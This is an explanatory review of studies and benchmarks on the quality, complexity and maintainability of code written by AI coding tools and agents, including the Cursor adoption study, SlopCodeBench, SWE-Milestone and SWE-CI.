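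Static analysis tools do not detect that a shop's loyalty scheme wrongly treats a euro as a dollar, or that code is in the wrong module. It is also unclear which of their scores matter. Cai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, studied more than 1,200 projects at Google because nobody had established which measures of complexity correlate with maintenance effort, or how to measure that effort objectively.

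Clone detectors look for matching text. GitClear counts only repeats of five lines or more, so it would miss a four-line price calculation copied into 20 files. It would also miss code that does the same calculation but is written differently, which an agent tends to produce when it hasn't seen the original. This could be another reason Mao and colleagues found so little duplication in AI code.

Asking another AI to judge the code has problems too. In *If coding is solved, what now?*, Sebastian (2026), who works on measuring sloppy code at the company Earendil, found that asking a model for a score from 1 to 10 was little better than drawing a random number. When a model is asked to choose between two solutions, its choice can change if someone renames them, although larger models do this less. Sebastian considers human judgement better but too slow for large benchmarks, and found that counting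 added lines works surprisingly well. That measure would stop working if anyone trained models to keep the count low.

Sebastian also compared agents' code from a benchmark with code from established projects. Duplicated or needlessly wordy lines averaged 33% of the agents' code and 15% of the projects' code, and the agents put more of their code into a few complex functions. Some of the gap may exist because the benchmark programs were new and the projects were mature.

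A more promising approach is to write a separate structural test for each task. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) tested 23 combinations of models and tools on 21 C++ tasks, checking both whether the program worked and whether the change respected the design. In 64 of the 483 results (13%), the program behaved correctly but the structure was wrong, so ordinary tests would have passed it. But someone has to decide in advance what the right structure is, which is feasible for 21 tasks but not for millions of commits.

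### Where the studies agree

AI code is not consistently worse than human code, line for line, across studies. Its functions are at least as simple as human ones, and its density of warnings depends on the model, the language and which rules are counted. Raw output from older models had more security flaws, but Mao and colleagues found no overall difference in high-risk warnings in code that developers had accepted. Most of these results predate the strongest agents, which could have raised or lowered the density, since the models are better but people read less of the code they produce.

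The evidence is more consistent about error handling. GitClear found more code that can hide errors, and Mao and colleagues found that error-handling problems made up a larger share of the warnings in AI code. There is slightly weaker evidence that AI code makes poor use of the project's existing code. New code in GitClear's data calls other functions less often, and the developers Tufano interviewed describe AI rewriting things that already existed.

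Both faults make later changes harder, even if they don't raise the number of defects per line. More code adds repair work even when the defect rate stays the same, because warnings tend to increase with project size. Meanwhile, GitClear's figures suggest that developers now devote a much smaller share of their changes to old code.

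## What happens to a project in the months after it adopts an AI coding tool?

To find out whether extra complexity slows a project down later, researchers have to follow the same projects from before they adopt an AI tool until well afterwards, because comparing AI code with human code at a single moment cannot show this. If the argument against AI coding is right, output should jump, complexity should climb, and output should then fall back because of it.

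In *Speed at the Cost of Quality?*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. Output jumped and then fell back, and by their main estimate code complexity rose. But their figures imply that the added complexity explains only a small part of the fall in output.

### Separating Cursor's effect from everything else

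Developers can save a file of instructions for Cursor in a project, such as which naming style to follow. He et al. searched GitHub for these files and took the date of a project's earliest one as the date it adopted Cursor. To exclude toy projects and spam, they kept only projects that at least ten GitHub users had "starred", which is a kind of bookmark. The remaining 806 projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and half had three contributors or fewer.

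A project's output can change for many reasons after it adopts a tool, so He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines in a typical month before it adopts Cursor and 1,300 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 1,000 lines to 1,100. The adopter would presumably have reached 1,100 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 200 lines, or 18%, instead of 300 lines, or 30%.

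A constant gap between the groups does not bias the result, because the method compares only changes. The method assumes that without Cursor, the adopters would have followed the same trend as the other projects. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before adoption, and under He and colleagues' main method they did.

To find similar projects, the researchers estimated how likely each project on GitHub was to adopt Cursor, based on its recent activity. They then matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and used the same programming language, which produced 1,380 comparison projects. The match was far from perfect, since the average adopter had about 1,080 pull requests before adoption and the average comparison project had about 270. Many of the comparison projects probably used Copilot or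 ChatGPT too, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to the tools people already had.

### A two-month burst

He and colleagues recorded each project's monthly commits and added lines until August 2025. They also used SonarQube to measure total warnings, total cognitive complexity and the share of duplicated lines. The table gives the average change after adoption under three statistical methods. Parentheses mark results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

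| | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Commits per month | (+2.6%) | +17.8% | (−0.7%) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | (−10.5%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | (−3.8%) |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7.0%) | (+1.6%) | (−0.3%) |

The increase in output was brief, which the averages don't show. By the main method, projects added 281% more lines than expected in the first month, or nearly four times as many, and 48% more in the second. Commits were 55% higher than expected in the first month and 15% higher in the second. From the third month on, neither measure differed reliably from what the project would have done without Cursor. Warnings and complexity stayed high for all six months covered by the month-by-month estimates.

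All three methods show the burst, but not all of them show the rise in warnings and complexity. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted in the same month, then averages the estimates. According to He and colleagues, many of these groups contain fewer than 100 projects, which makes the result imprecise.

Imprecision alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because the 95% intervals for complexity don't overlap. The interval runs from about −23% to +20% under Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and from about +27% to +57% under the main one. The main method also adjusts for changes in a project after adoption, such as its number of contributors, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's adjusts only for what was true beforehand. Statisticians haven't settled which is better here, and He and colleagues ask readers to treat the quality results with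 caution. The two-way fixed effects column deserves the least weight, because that method can use projects that already have Cursor as the comparison for later adopters.

He and colleagues also sorted a sample of 195,010 warnings from the adopters by type. Across all their categories, a project gained about 132 new warnings a month before Cursor and about 244 afterwards. Some 60% of the increase came from four categories: naming, leftover code such as unused variables, overly complex functions and code style. Warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 a month and security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8, together accounting for less than 4% of the increase. Warnings about outdated ways of calling other software fell.

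This sample has no comparison group, and SonarQube may have deleted some older warnings that developers had already resolved, which would make the months before adoption look cleaner than they were. If the breakdown is roughly right, adopting Cursor mostly added code that is untidy or hard to read, and few detectable bugs. Such code should slow later work, but that still needs to be checked.

### How much did the complexity slow projects down?

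A busy month makes code more complex, and complex code may lead to a slow month. To separate the two, He and colleagues used a technique, the generalised method of moments, that relies on values from earlier months, which later events cannot have influenced. Their model of the lines a project adds is roughly:

log(lines added next month) = 1.044 (if the project uses Cursor) − 0.718 × log(complexity) + 0.869 × log(lines of code) + other terms

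The −0.718 is an elasticity, so if complexity is multiplied by some factor, later output is multiplied by that factor to the power −0.718. A separate model that uses warnings instead of complexity gives −0.588.

| Change | Lines added are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Project adopts Cursor | 2.84 |
| Complexity rises by 41.6% | 0.78 |
| Warnings rise by 30.3% | 0.86 |
| Complexity doubles | 0.61 |
| Warnings double | 0.67 |

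Adopting the tool nearly triples a project's output, but the estimated rise in complexity cuts later output by about 22%. With both effects combined, the project adds 2.2 times as many lines as before.

He and colleagues write that a doubling of complexity cuts output by 64.5% and a doubling of warnings cuts it by 50.3%, but their coefficients imply cuts of 39% and about a third. The most likely explanation is a sign error. Two to the power 0.718 is 1.645, so 64.5% is how much output would rise if complexity halved.

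He and colleagues' break-even figures, however, do fit the coefficients. Complexity would have to reach about 4.3 times its old level, or warnings about 5.9 times theirs, to cancel the gain from adopting Cursor. The actual increases were far smaller, so the researchers conclude that technical debt alone probably cannot explain why the gain disappeared.

Even the 22% may be too high, because of the lines-of-code term. Larger projects tend to add more lines, so if code and complexity grow in the same proportion, the 0.869 and the −0.718 nearly cancel out. Only complexity that grows faster than the code slows the project down. He and colleagues attribute much of the extra complexity to codebases getting bigger. In a companion model that allows for this, Cursor raises complexity by 9% and has no clear effect on warnings. A 9% rise would cut output by about 6%, at least at first. (It's hard to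 say which figure is the right one to use, because the paper lists lines of code among the controls for the 41.6% estimate too.)

The model also assumes that Cursor has the same effect in every month, so it predicts that projects will still be adding twice as many lines half a year later. In fact, they were back to normal by the third month, and the model leaves out whatever ended the burst. The result is still some evidence for the fourth step of the argument, since more complex code was associated with less output later, but it does not adequately explain the fifth step, in which the early gain disappears.

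### Did developers stop using it?

He and colleagues propose an alternative, a cycle of excitement, frustration and abandonment. In this account, developers first try Cursor on work that suits it, such as quick prototypes. Then they reach tricky bugs or unfamiliar parts of an old program, spend their time checking and correcting the AI, and use it less or give up. Volunteers on an open-source project can drop a tool whenever they like. He and colleagues call this cycle highly plausible but cannot test it, because an instruction file shows only that somebody once set Cursor up, not whether anyone still uses it.

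Other evidence suggests that most developers who try AI tools keep them. In a survey for *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of developers relied on AI tools more than when they first adopted them, and 14.5% relied on them less. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that 94.2% of users at one company kept using its in-house AI tool. *AIDev* (2026), a paper about pull requests by coding agents, cites research in which frustration with AI tools was common but rarely made people abandon them. None of this evidence is about volunteers who tried Cursor in 2024, though, and people who answer a survey about AI tools are more likely to still be using them.

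He and colleagues did run one indirect check, and found that the effects on speed and quality were both stronger in months when somebody edited a project's Cursor file, which suggests active use. But an edit to a saved file is itself a commit, so those months always include some activity. A lack of edits is also weak evidence that a project wasn't using Cursor. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that companies never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first saving them.

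Like the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, people may also have adopted the tool just as they were starting a big piece of work. Output would then jump while that work lasted and return to normal afterward, even if the tool made no difference. With three contributors, one person's busy month is enough to move the total. This timing would also help explain why output nearly quadrupled in the first month, since no trial has found that AI speeds developers up by nearly that much.

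If the burst was partly a planned sprint, the 2.84 in the feedback model is also too high, and complexity would need to rise by less than 4.3 times to cancel Cursor's actual contribution. This is a reason not to rule out technical debt entirely.

### Agents that open their own pull requests

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the study with agents such as Codex and Claude Code, using the public dataset behind *AIDev*. It dated each project's adoption to the month of its first pull request from an agent, which is better evidence of use than an instruction file. Most of the projects adopted agents in the spring and early summer of 2025.

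They separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor from 117 that already had one. Parentheses mark results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already had an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36.3% | (+3.1%) |
| Lines added per month | +76.6% | (−6.3%) |
| Static analysis warnings | +17.7% | (+19.0%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |
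| Share of comment lines | (+4.3%) | +22.3% |

The paper's headline figures, 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity, are averages of the two columns. (Projects that had saved instructions for their AI tools fared better on both, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found when they reanalysed the same data.)

Projects that adopted agents as their first AI coding tool had a lasting gain in output. They added 216% more lines in the month of adoption and between 49% and 109% more in the next six months. Projects that already had an AI editor got a small boost for about three months after adopting agents. By the sixth month, their commits were about 35% below what Agarwal and colleagues would have expected without agents, and their added lines were 61% below.

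Complexity rose by a similar amount in both groups, but output rose in one and fell in the other. Based on the elasticity from the Cursor study, the added complexity would cut output by about 19% in the agent-first group and 23% in the other. These estimates are rough because the elasticity comes from a different study, but the gap of four percentage points between them is too small to explain the difference in output.

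Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects with an AI editor had already made most of the available gains. Those projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars compared with 68 for the others, so their maintainers may have had more review and coordination to do before they could merge an agent's work.

The lasting gain in the other group may be partly due to how Agarwal and colleagues chose their sample. They included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, which leaves out those that tried an agent once or twice and gave up. If the burst in the Cursor study ended because projects abandoned the tool, a sample without such projects should show a longer burst, and it does. But the rule also selects for projects that stayed busy for unrelated reasons, so the true increase in lines is probably smaller than 77%.

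The results are less reliable for projects that already used an AI editor before adopting an agent. Only 73 comparison projects were available, and complexity was already unusually high two months before adoption. An agent can't have caused that, although the AI editor might have. Agarwal and colleagues call these early differences "concerning".

### The connections between parts

SonarQube's complexity score measures only how tangled individual functions are, so it can miss tight coupling between simple functions. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) therefore examines architecture, using difference-in-differences to compare 74 Java projects that showed signs of agent use with 77 that didn't, from six months before adoption to six months after.

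The researchers used Arcan, a tool that looks for structural problems, or "architectural smells". One is a circular dependency, where two or more parts depend on each other, so nobody can safely change one alone. Another is a package that does too many jobs.

After adoption, the projects' code grew by 12.8%, while their total number of code smells hardly changed (+1.1%). The number of smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement.

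Still, the smell result is more favorable to AI coding than the complexity results. If agents had been connecting new code to everything else, smells should have grown at least as fast as the code. Growth that fast is unlikely, because a range calculated from the reported significance level runs from about 8% fewer smells to 11% more.

Six months may be too short for structural damage to appear, and Arcan does not detect all of it. A fourth copy of the online shop's price calculation, for example, creates no circular dependency, and Arcan would not count it. The only sign of damage was a 5.8% rise in cases where a package depends on another that is more likely to change. Larsen and Moghaddam tested four types of smell, so this rise may well be due to chance.

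### Companies where the gain lasted

All these projects are open source, and most of the data cover tools that were new in 2024 and 2025. Company records from 2026 show no sign of a two-month burst. For example, the 24% gain that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found at Microsoft did not clearly fade over nearly four months.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two reasons why their results differ from the Cursor study's. First, the agents of 2026 are a newer generation of tool. Second, the Cursor study tracks whole projects, where the average effect can shrink as adoption spreads from enthusiasts to less interested contributors. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed the same engineers throughout. They did not measure complexity, and they acknowledge that 16 weeks is too short to detect a slow decline.

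*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one medium-sized software company for much longer than the Cursor study, which Hao He also led. It uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company's logs record who used AI in which month, so the researchers didn't have to guess AI use from files.

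Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% as they used it more. The company approached its target only in the tenth month. With Cursor, by contrast, the first month was by far the best. The company required developers to use AI, paid for the tools and set no limit on usage, which may have kept people going through the frustrating early period when volunteers would have given up.

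The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't simply splitting up their work. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The researchers also regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

The share of changes that developers later undid and the number of follow-up fixes both stayed level, so obvious defects did not surge. But these measures count only problems that somebody notices, and people were looking less closely. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Code can also get harder to change for a long time before anyone has to undo anything.

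The gain was concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in older ones, some of which date back to 2012. Tangled old code may limit what AI can add, as critics of AI coding would predict. Or AI may be better at writing new features than modifying old ones, whatever the state of the code. If tangled code is the cause, the repositories that AI is now filling quickly should also become harder for it to add to within a few years, but the records end in April 2026, too early to test this.

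## Do errors compound when AI agents build on their own code?

Records of real projects cover only a year or two of heavy AI use, and people usually step in before the code gets too bad. Some benchmarks instead have an agent make many changes in a row to one program without human help. In these tests, agents mostly make their code worse as they go and often break features that used to work. So errors do accumulate, at least when nobody intervenes, but it is harder to show that they compound, meaning that old mistakes cause new ones.

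### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a team makes *v* changes to its program each month and starts the month with *E* open errors, which can be defects or pieces of bad structure. A change to a clean program introduces *q* errors on average. Each open error raises that average by *c*, because a developer may copy it, build around it or rely on code that doesn't do what it appears to do. The team repairs *r* errors a month, so

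errors at the end of the month = E + v(q + cE) − r

If q = 0.05, c = 0.0005 and E = 50, each change introduces 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 errors, so existing errors cause a third of the new ones. At 100 changes a month, the team adds 7.5 errors and repairs 8, so it just keeps up. If AI doubles the number of changes and the team still repairs 8 errors a month, it adds 15 errors in the first month and more in every month after that.

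| Changes a month | Repairs a month | Open errors at the start | Open errors after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 50 | 44 |
| 200 | 8 | 50 | 162 |
| 200 | 16 | 50 | 34 |
| 100 | 8 | 70 | 76 |

If open errors had no effect on new ones (c = 0), the team in the second row would end with 70 errors instead of 162, so compounding accounts for most of its errors.

The last row shows a tipping point. Errors hold steady at (r − vq)/(vc), which is 60 for a team that makes 100 changes and 8 repairs a month. If the team starts with fewer errors than that, the number slowly falls, but if it starts with more, the number grows every month even though the team makes just as many repairs. At 200 changes and 8 repairs there is no safe level, because the changes would add 10 errors a month even to a program that had none, more than the team repairs. Doubling the repairs to 16 returns the tipping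 point to 60.

If a more careful AI halves q to 0.025 and nothing else changes, the second team still ends up with 82 open errors.

These numbers are made up, and real errors vary widely in how much trouble they cause. But the model separates accumulation from compounding, which are easy to confuse. Errors can accumulate because *r* is too small, even if *c* is zero. They compound only if *c* is above zero, and to detect that, a researcher has to compare work on damaged code with the same work on clean code.

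### Agents that have to live with their own decisions

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, an agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program that meets a specification. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and has to extend the program it wrote. The specifications describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests.

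One problem asks for a tool that searches through source code:

1. The tool searches Python files for an exact phrase or a text pattern.
2. It also has to search JavaScript and C++ files, and each search rule can name the languages it applies to.
3. It has to match the structure of code as well as its text. A rule can contain a placeholder such as $X, which stands for any single piece of code, so the tool has to break each file down into its grammatical parts.
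4. It gains rules that select particular kinds of code element, and it can automatically rewrite the code it finds.
5. It has to handle Go, Rust and Java too.

An agent would pass the tests at stage 1 whether it scattered Python-specific code through the tool or put everything specific to one language behind a common interface. If it scattered the code, it has to rework it at stages 2 and 5, whereas with the interface it can mostly just add languages.

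In one agent's solution, a function that looks for matches had grown to 117 lines by stage 5. It had a branch for each kind of rule, then branched by kind again inside the loop that collected the results.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure this kind of growth with a score they call structural erosion. They first give every function *f* a "mass" that depends on its cyclomatic complexity (CC) and its number of lines of source code (SLOC):

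mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in complex functions:

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

In a problem called forge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function with a complexity of 13 and a mass of about 80. Eight checkpoints into the problem, the function had grown to 240 lines, with a complexity of 92 and a mass of about 1,425. It handled seven command-line options, each with its own nearly identical pair of branches, although one shared helper function would have been enough. If the rest of the program had been simple functions with a total mass of 400, erosion would have risen from 17% to 78%.

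Large functions like this are hard for whoever works on the code next. In an article, Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, quotes a complaint that when a function has ten branches nested seven deep, "it's more work to try and figure out what's going on" than to rewrite it.

The second score, verbosity, covers waste:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines ÷ all lines

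The researchers wrote 137 rules against wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that breaks several rules counts once.

Both scores are crude. Erosion adds a function's whole mass to the numerator if its complexity is above 10, and none of it otherwise. An agent could also lower its erosion score by splitting a long function into arbitrary pieces that are no easier to follow.

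### What happened over the checkpoints

The researchers tested 15 models and scored each checkpoint in three ways. A "core" pass requires passing only the tests for behaviour that the specification spells out. An "isolated" pass requires passing every new test for that checkpoint, and a "strict" pass also requires passing all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints). Its isolated score was 28.1% and its core score was 66.8%. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

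The strict score would fall over a run even without compounding. An agent that never fixes earlier failures and has an independent 28% chance of passing each checkpoint would pass both of the first two only 8% of the time. The core score is a better test because it ignores failures inherited from earlier checkpoints. It also fell: agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints and 35.5% of last ones. But the last specification in a problem may just be harder than the first. Agents never start from a clean version of the earlier code, so the benchmark's results can't separate the effect of a harder task from that of worse existing code.

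The code's structure deteriorated. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program went from 3.6 complex functions to 23.7, and the complexity of its worst function rose from 27.5 to 69. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

The agent's average model cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times from start to finish. The programs were also growing, and an agent has to read more of a bigger program, so the increase may not be the slowdown that critics of AI coding predict. In the appendix, the cost of the next checkpoint correlates more strongly with lines of code (0.50) than with erosion (0.17).

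Erosion barely predicts failure. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint is −0.018, and none of the other quality measures did much better than the line count, at −0.21. The agents' code got worse by Orlanski and colleagues' measures, and so did their performance on the tasks, but these data show very little sign that one caused the other. An effect could take longer than one checkpoint to appear, but with at most eight checkpoints, there isn't much room to look for one.

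### The comparison with human projects

To see whether code written by people decays in the same way, the researchers measured up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python projects, ranging from hobby projects to famous frameworks.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
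| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Agents' code scored about twice as badly as human code on both measures, and popular human projects scored no better or worse than obscure ones. Human code grows more verbose nearly as often as agents' code, but much more slowly.

The speeds are hard to compare, though. An agent's step is a new feature in a program that may be a few hundred lines long, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled commits in a codebase that may be so large that one feature barely changes the average. The agents were also instructed to meet the specification and told, "That is all you need to do," whereas the human developers presumably expected to maintain their code. A fairer comparison would have people solve the same 36 problems under the same instructions.

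One human-written project, Hugging Face's Transformers library for running language models, has more verbose code than the average agent writes. Its verbosity score is 0.45 because it keeps a separate copy of much the same code for each family of models. This duplication can be reasonable when the copies are meant to diverge.

The benchmark also wipes the conversation between checkpoints while keeping the program, so an agent can't remember why it organised the code as it did. According to *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026), this constraint shapes the whole result. That is a fair point about a developer who keeps one long session going. But a different agent or a new employee also has only the code to go on, which is when maintainability matters most.

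### Asking for cleaner code

The researchers also tried two prompts that asked for high-quality code. The "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, such as giant functions, heavy nesting and needless error checks. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make it correct and then refactor.

| | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, plain prompt | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
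| GPT 5.4, anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.4, plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT 5.5, plain prompt | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT 5.5, plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and about as verbose. So the finding that agents' code is twice as bad depends heavily on using prompts that don't ask for better code.

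With the prompts, agents started with better code, but it still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, about as fast as without them. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved from start to finish. If GPT 5.5's erosion grew at the average pace, it would take about ten more checkpoints to rise from 0.21 to the human average.

Cleaner code also didn't help the agents pass more tests. Averaged over three models, the strict score fell by 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with plan-first, and checkpoints cost 12.1% more. If tidy code made later changes much easier, some benefit would likely appear by the last checkpoints. Perhaps the runs were too short, or an instruction to avoid extra checks led agents to leave out error handling that the hidden tests checked.

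### Newer models

GPT 5.5 was the newest model in the 2026 paper, and several generations have followed it. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes many of them, all tested on the same 196 checkpoints.

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high (best in the paper) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
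| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

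GPT 6 Astra's best run passed 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT 5.5. Anthropic's models have improved more, from 8.2% for Opus 4.7 to 14.3% for Opus 5.5. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, although both appear on other benchmarks that Snorkel AI hosts.

This is little progress for models that score near the maximum on many other coding tests. Agents may not have learned to extend their own work. Alternatively, the hidden tests may check edge cases that the specifications leave out, which would hold every model back about equally. The researchers reviewed every problem and concluded that it was solvable in principle, but without human scores, nobody knows how well a good developer would do.

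The newer models' code isn't reliably tidier either, with erosion between 0.47 and 0.79. Erosion seems to depend on effort. All three models tested at both medium and extra-high effort wrote less eroded code at the higher setting, but only one of them, GPT 6 Astra, also passed more of the strict checkpoints.

The site's verbosity figures are harder to use. It defines verbosity as the share of lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern, so verbosity can't be lower than the share that match a pattern. But for GPT 6 Astra's best run, it reports 16% verbosity and 83% of lines matching a wasteful pattern. Perhaps the two columns use different lists, since the site now counts 341 patterns and the paper has 137 rules.

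Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) summarises a smaller version of the benchmark that Dex Horthy, a developer, ran in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, passed 8 and 7 on two different hosting services. These results are weak evidence of an improvement on 14%, because Horthy ran each model only once and used only six of the problems, four of which the benchmark's site rates as easy. About 95% of Sol's lines and 86% of Fable's triggered at least one rule, which is too many for the rules to distinguish good code from bad, and Horthy suspected that the rules were too aggressive.

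### Clean code against the agent's own code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first published as EvoClaw, includes the comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks. It uses seven established open-source projects in five programming languages. AI agents sorted each project's past commits into "milestones", groups of commits that together deliver one function, and identified which milestones depend on others. The benchmark has 98 milestones in total, which change an average of 27 files each.

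Agents worked on the milestones under two conditions. In the isolated condition, they started each milestone from the project's real code at that point in its history. In the continuous condition, they started from the project's original code and built on their own work. Each milestone in this condition became available once they had finished the ones it depended on.

Each milestone has its own score, which combines the new features that work with the old ones that still do:

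recall = new tests passed ÷ new tests required

precision = (new tests passed + 1) ÷ (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A typical milestone has 17 new tests and about 6,200 old ones that must keep passing. An agent that passes all 17 and breaks nothing scores 100%. If it also breaks 100 old tests, its precision drops to 15% and its score to 26%.

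Leading models scored over 80% when tested on tasks in isolation, but when they had to build on their own code, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the milestones from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it started from clean code and 21.1% when it built on its own. The milestones were the same, so harder tasks can't explain the gap. Memory loss between milestones can't explain it either, because the agents kept their working context from one milestone to the next, in compressed form when it got too long.

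The gap still doesn't directly measure compounding, because the scoring can count one mistake many times. If an agent breaks 100 tests at the second milestone and never repairs them, they can keep failing at every later milestone and lower the scores even if the later work is perfect. Deng and colleagues found this pattern when they followed each broken test through the rest of a run by Opus 4.6. Inherited failures, and tests that could no longer run at all, made up a growing share of the total as the run went on.

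Their results on new features are evidence against strong compounding. Total recall kept growing in almost a straight line, so agents kept adding new features at nearly the same pace while old ones broke. In the model's terms, *r* was far too low, and *c* doesn't look very large. The researchers conclude that a "snowball effect" eventually stalls development entirely, but steady growth in working features doesn't fit well with a stall.

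Even so, there are signs of some compounding. The milestones that agents fully completed were mostly early ones with few dependencies. Through the middle of a run, they needed about 17% fewer steps than agents starting fresh because they already knew the code. Near the end, they needed many more steps because they had to debug their own earlier work, and some gave up.

Agents that read more of the code before editing it generally scored higher than other models from the same company. Agents that kept rewriting the same files without running tests scored worst. This suggests that repairs depend a good deal on habits, which companies can train into models.

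The newest models in this study were Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all now well behind the best. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.6 scored 36.3%, up from 25.9% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Current models would presumably score higher still, though Deng and colleagues give no basis for estimating by how much.

### When the agent learns what it broke

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more help. Each of its 100 tasks pairs an old version of a real Python project with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents have up to 20 rounds to make the old version pass the later version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, which a "programmer" agent then carries out. An agent that breaks something therefore has a good chance of finding out.

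The researchers score each round by how much of the distance the agent has covered. If the old version passes 100 tests, the target passes 150 and the current code passes 120, the score is 20/50 = 0.4. If the code falls to 90 tests, below where it began, the score is −10/100 = −0.1. They then average the rounds with weights that can grow over time:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ ÷ Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the score in round *i*. With γ = 1 every round counts equally, so an agent that scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 gets the same 0.4 as one that scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With γ = 2, the first gets 0.49 and the second 0.31. The idea is that an agent that writes messy code early on will do badly in the later rounds, which count for more.

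Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company in every case, and the largest gains came from models released in 2026. But most of the 20 models broke at least one test that had been passing in over three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half the tasks.

If errors compound, agents should break things more often in later rounds. That happened with 12 of the 20 models, close to what chance would give. For 11 of the 20, each breakage affected fewer tests as the rounds went on. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, which would make breakages more frequent even without compounding.

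On the tasks they solved, all 20 models wrote code that scored worse than the human developers' code on the "maintainability index", which is based partly on cyclomatic complexity. However, 15 of the models followed Python's style rules better than the humans had.

| | SlopCodeBench | SWE-Milestone | SWE-CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Empty folder | Real project | Real project |
| Length of a run | 3 to 8 checkpoints | 9 to 23 milestones | Up to 20 rounds |
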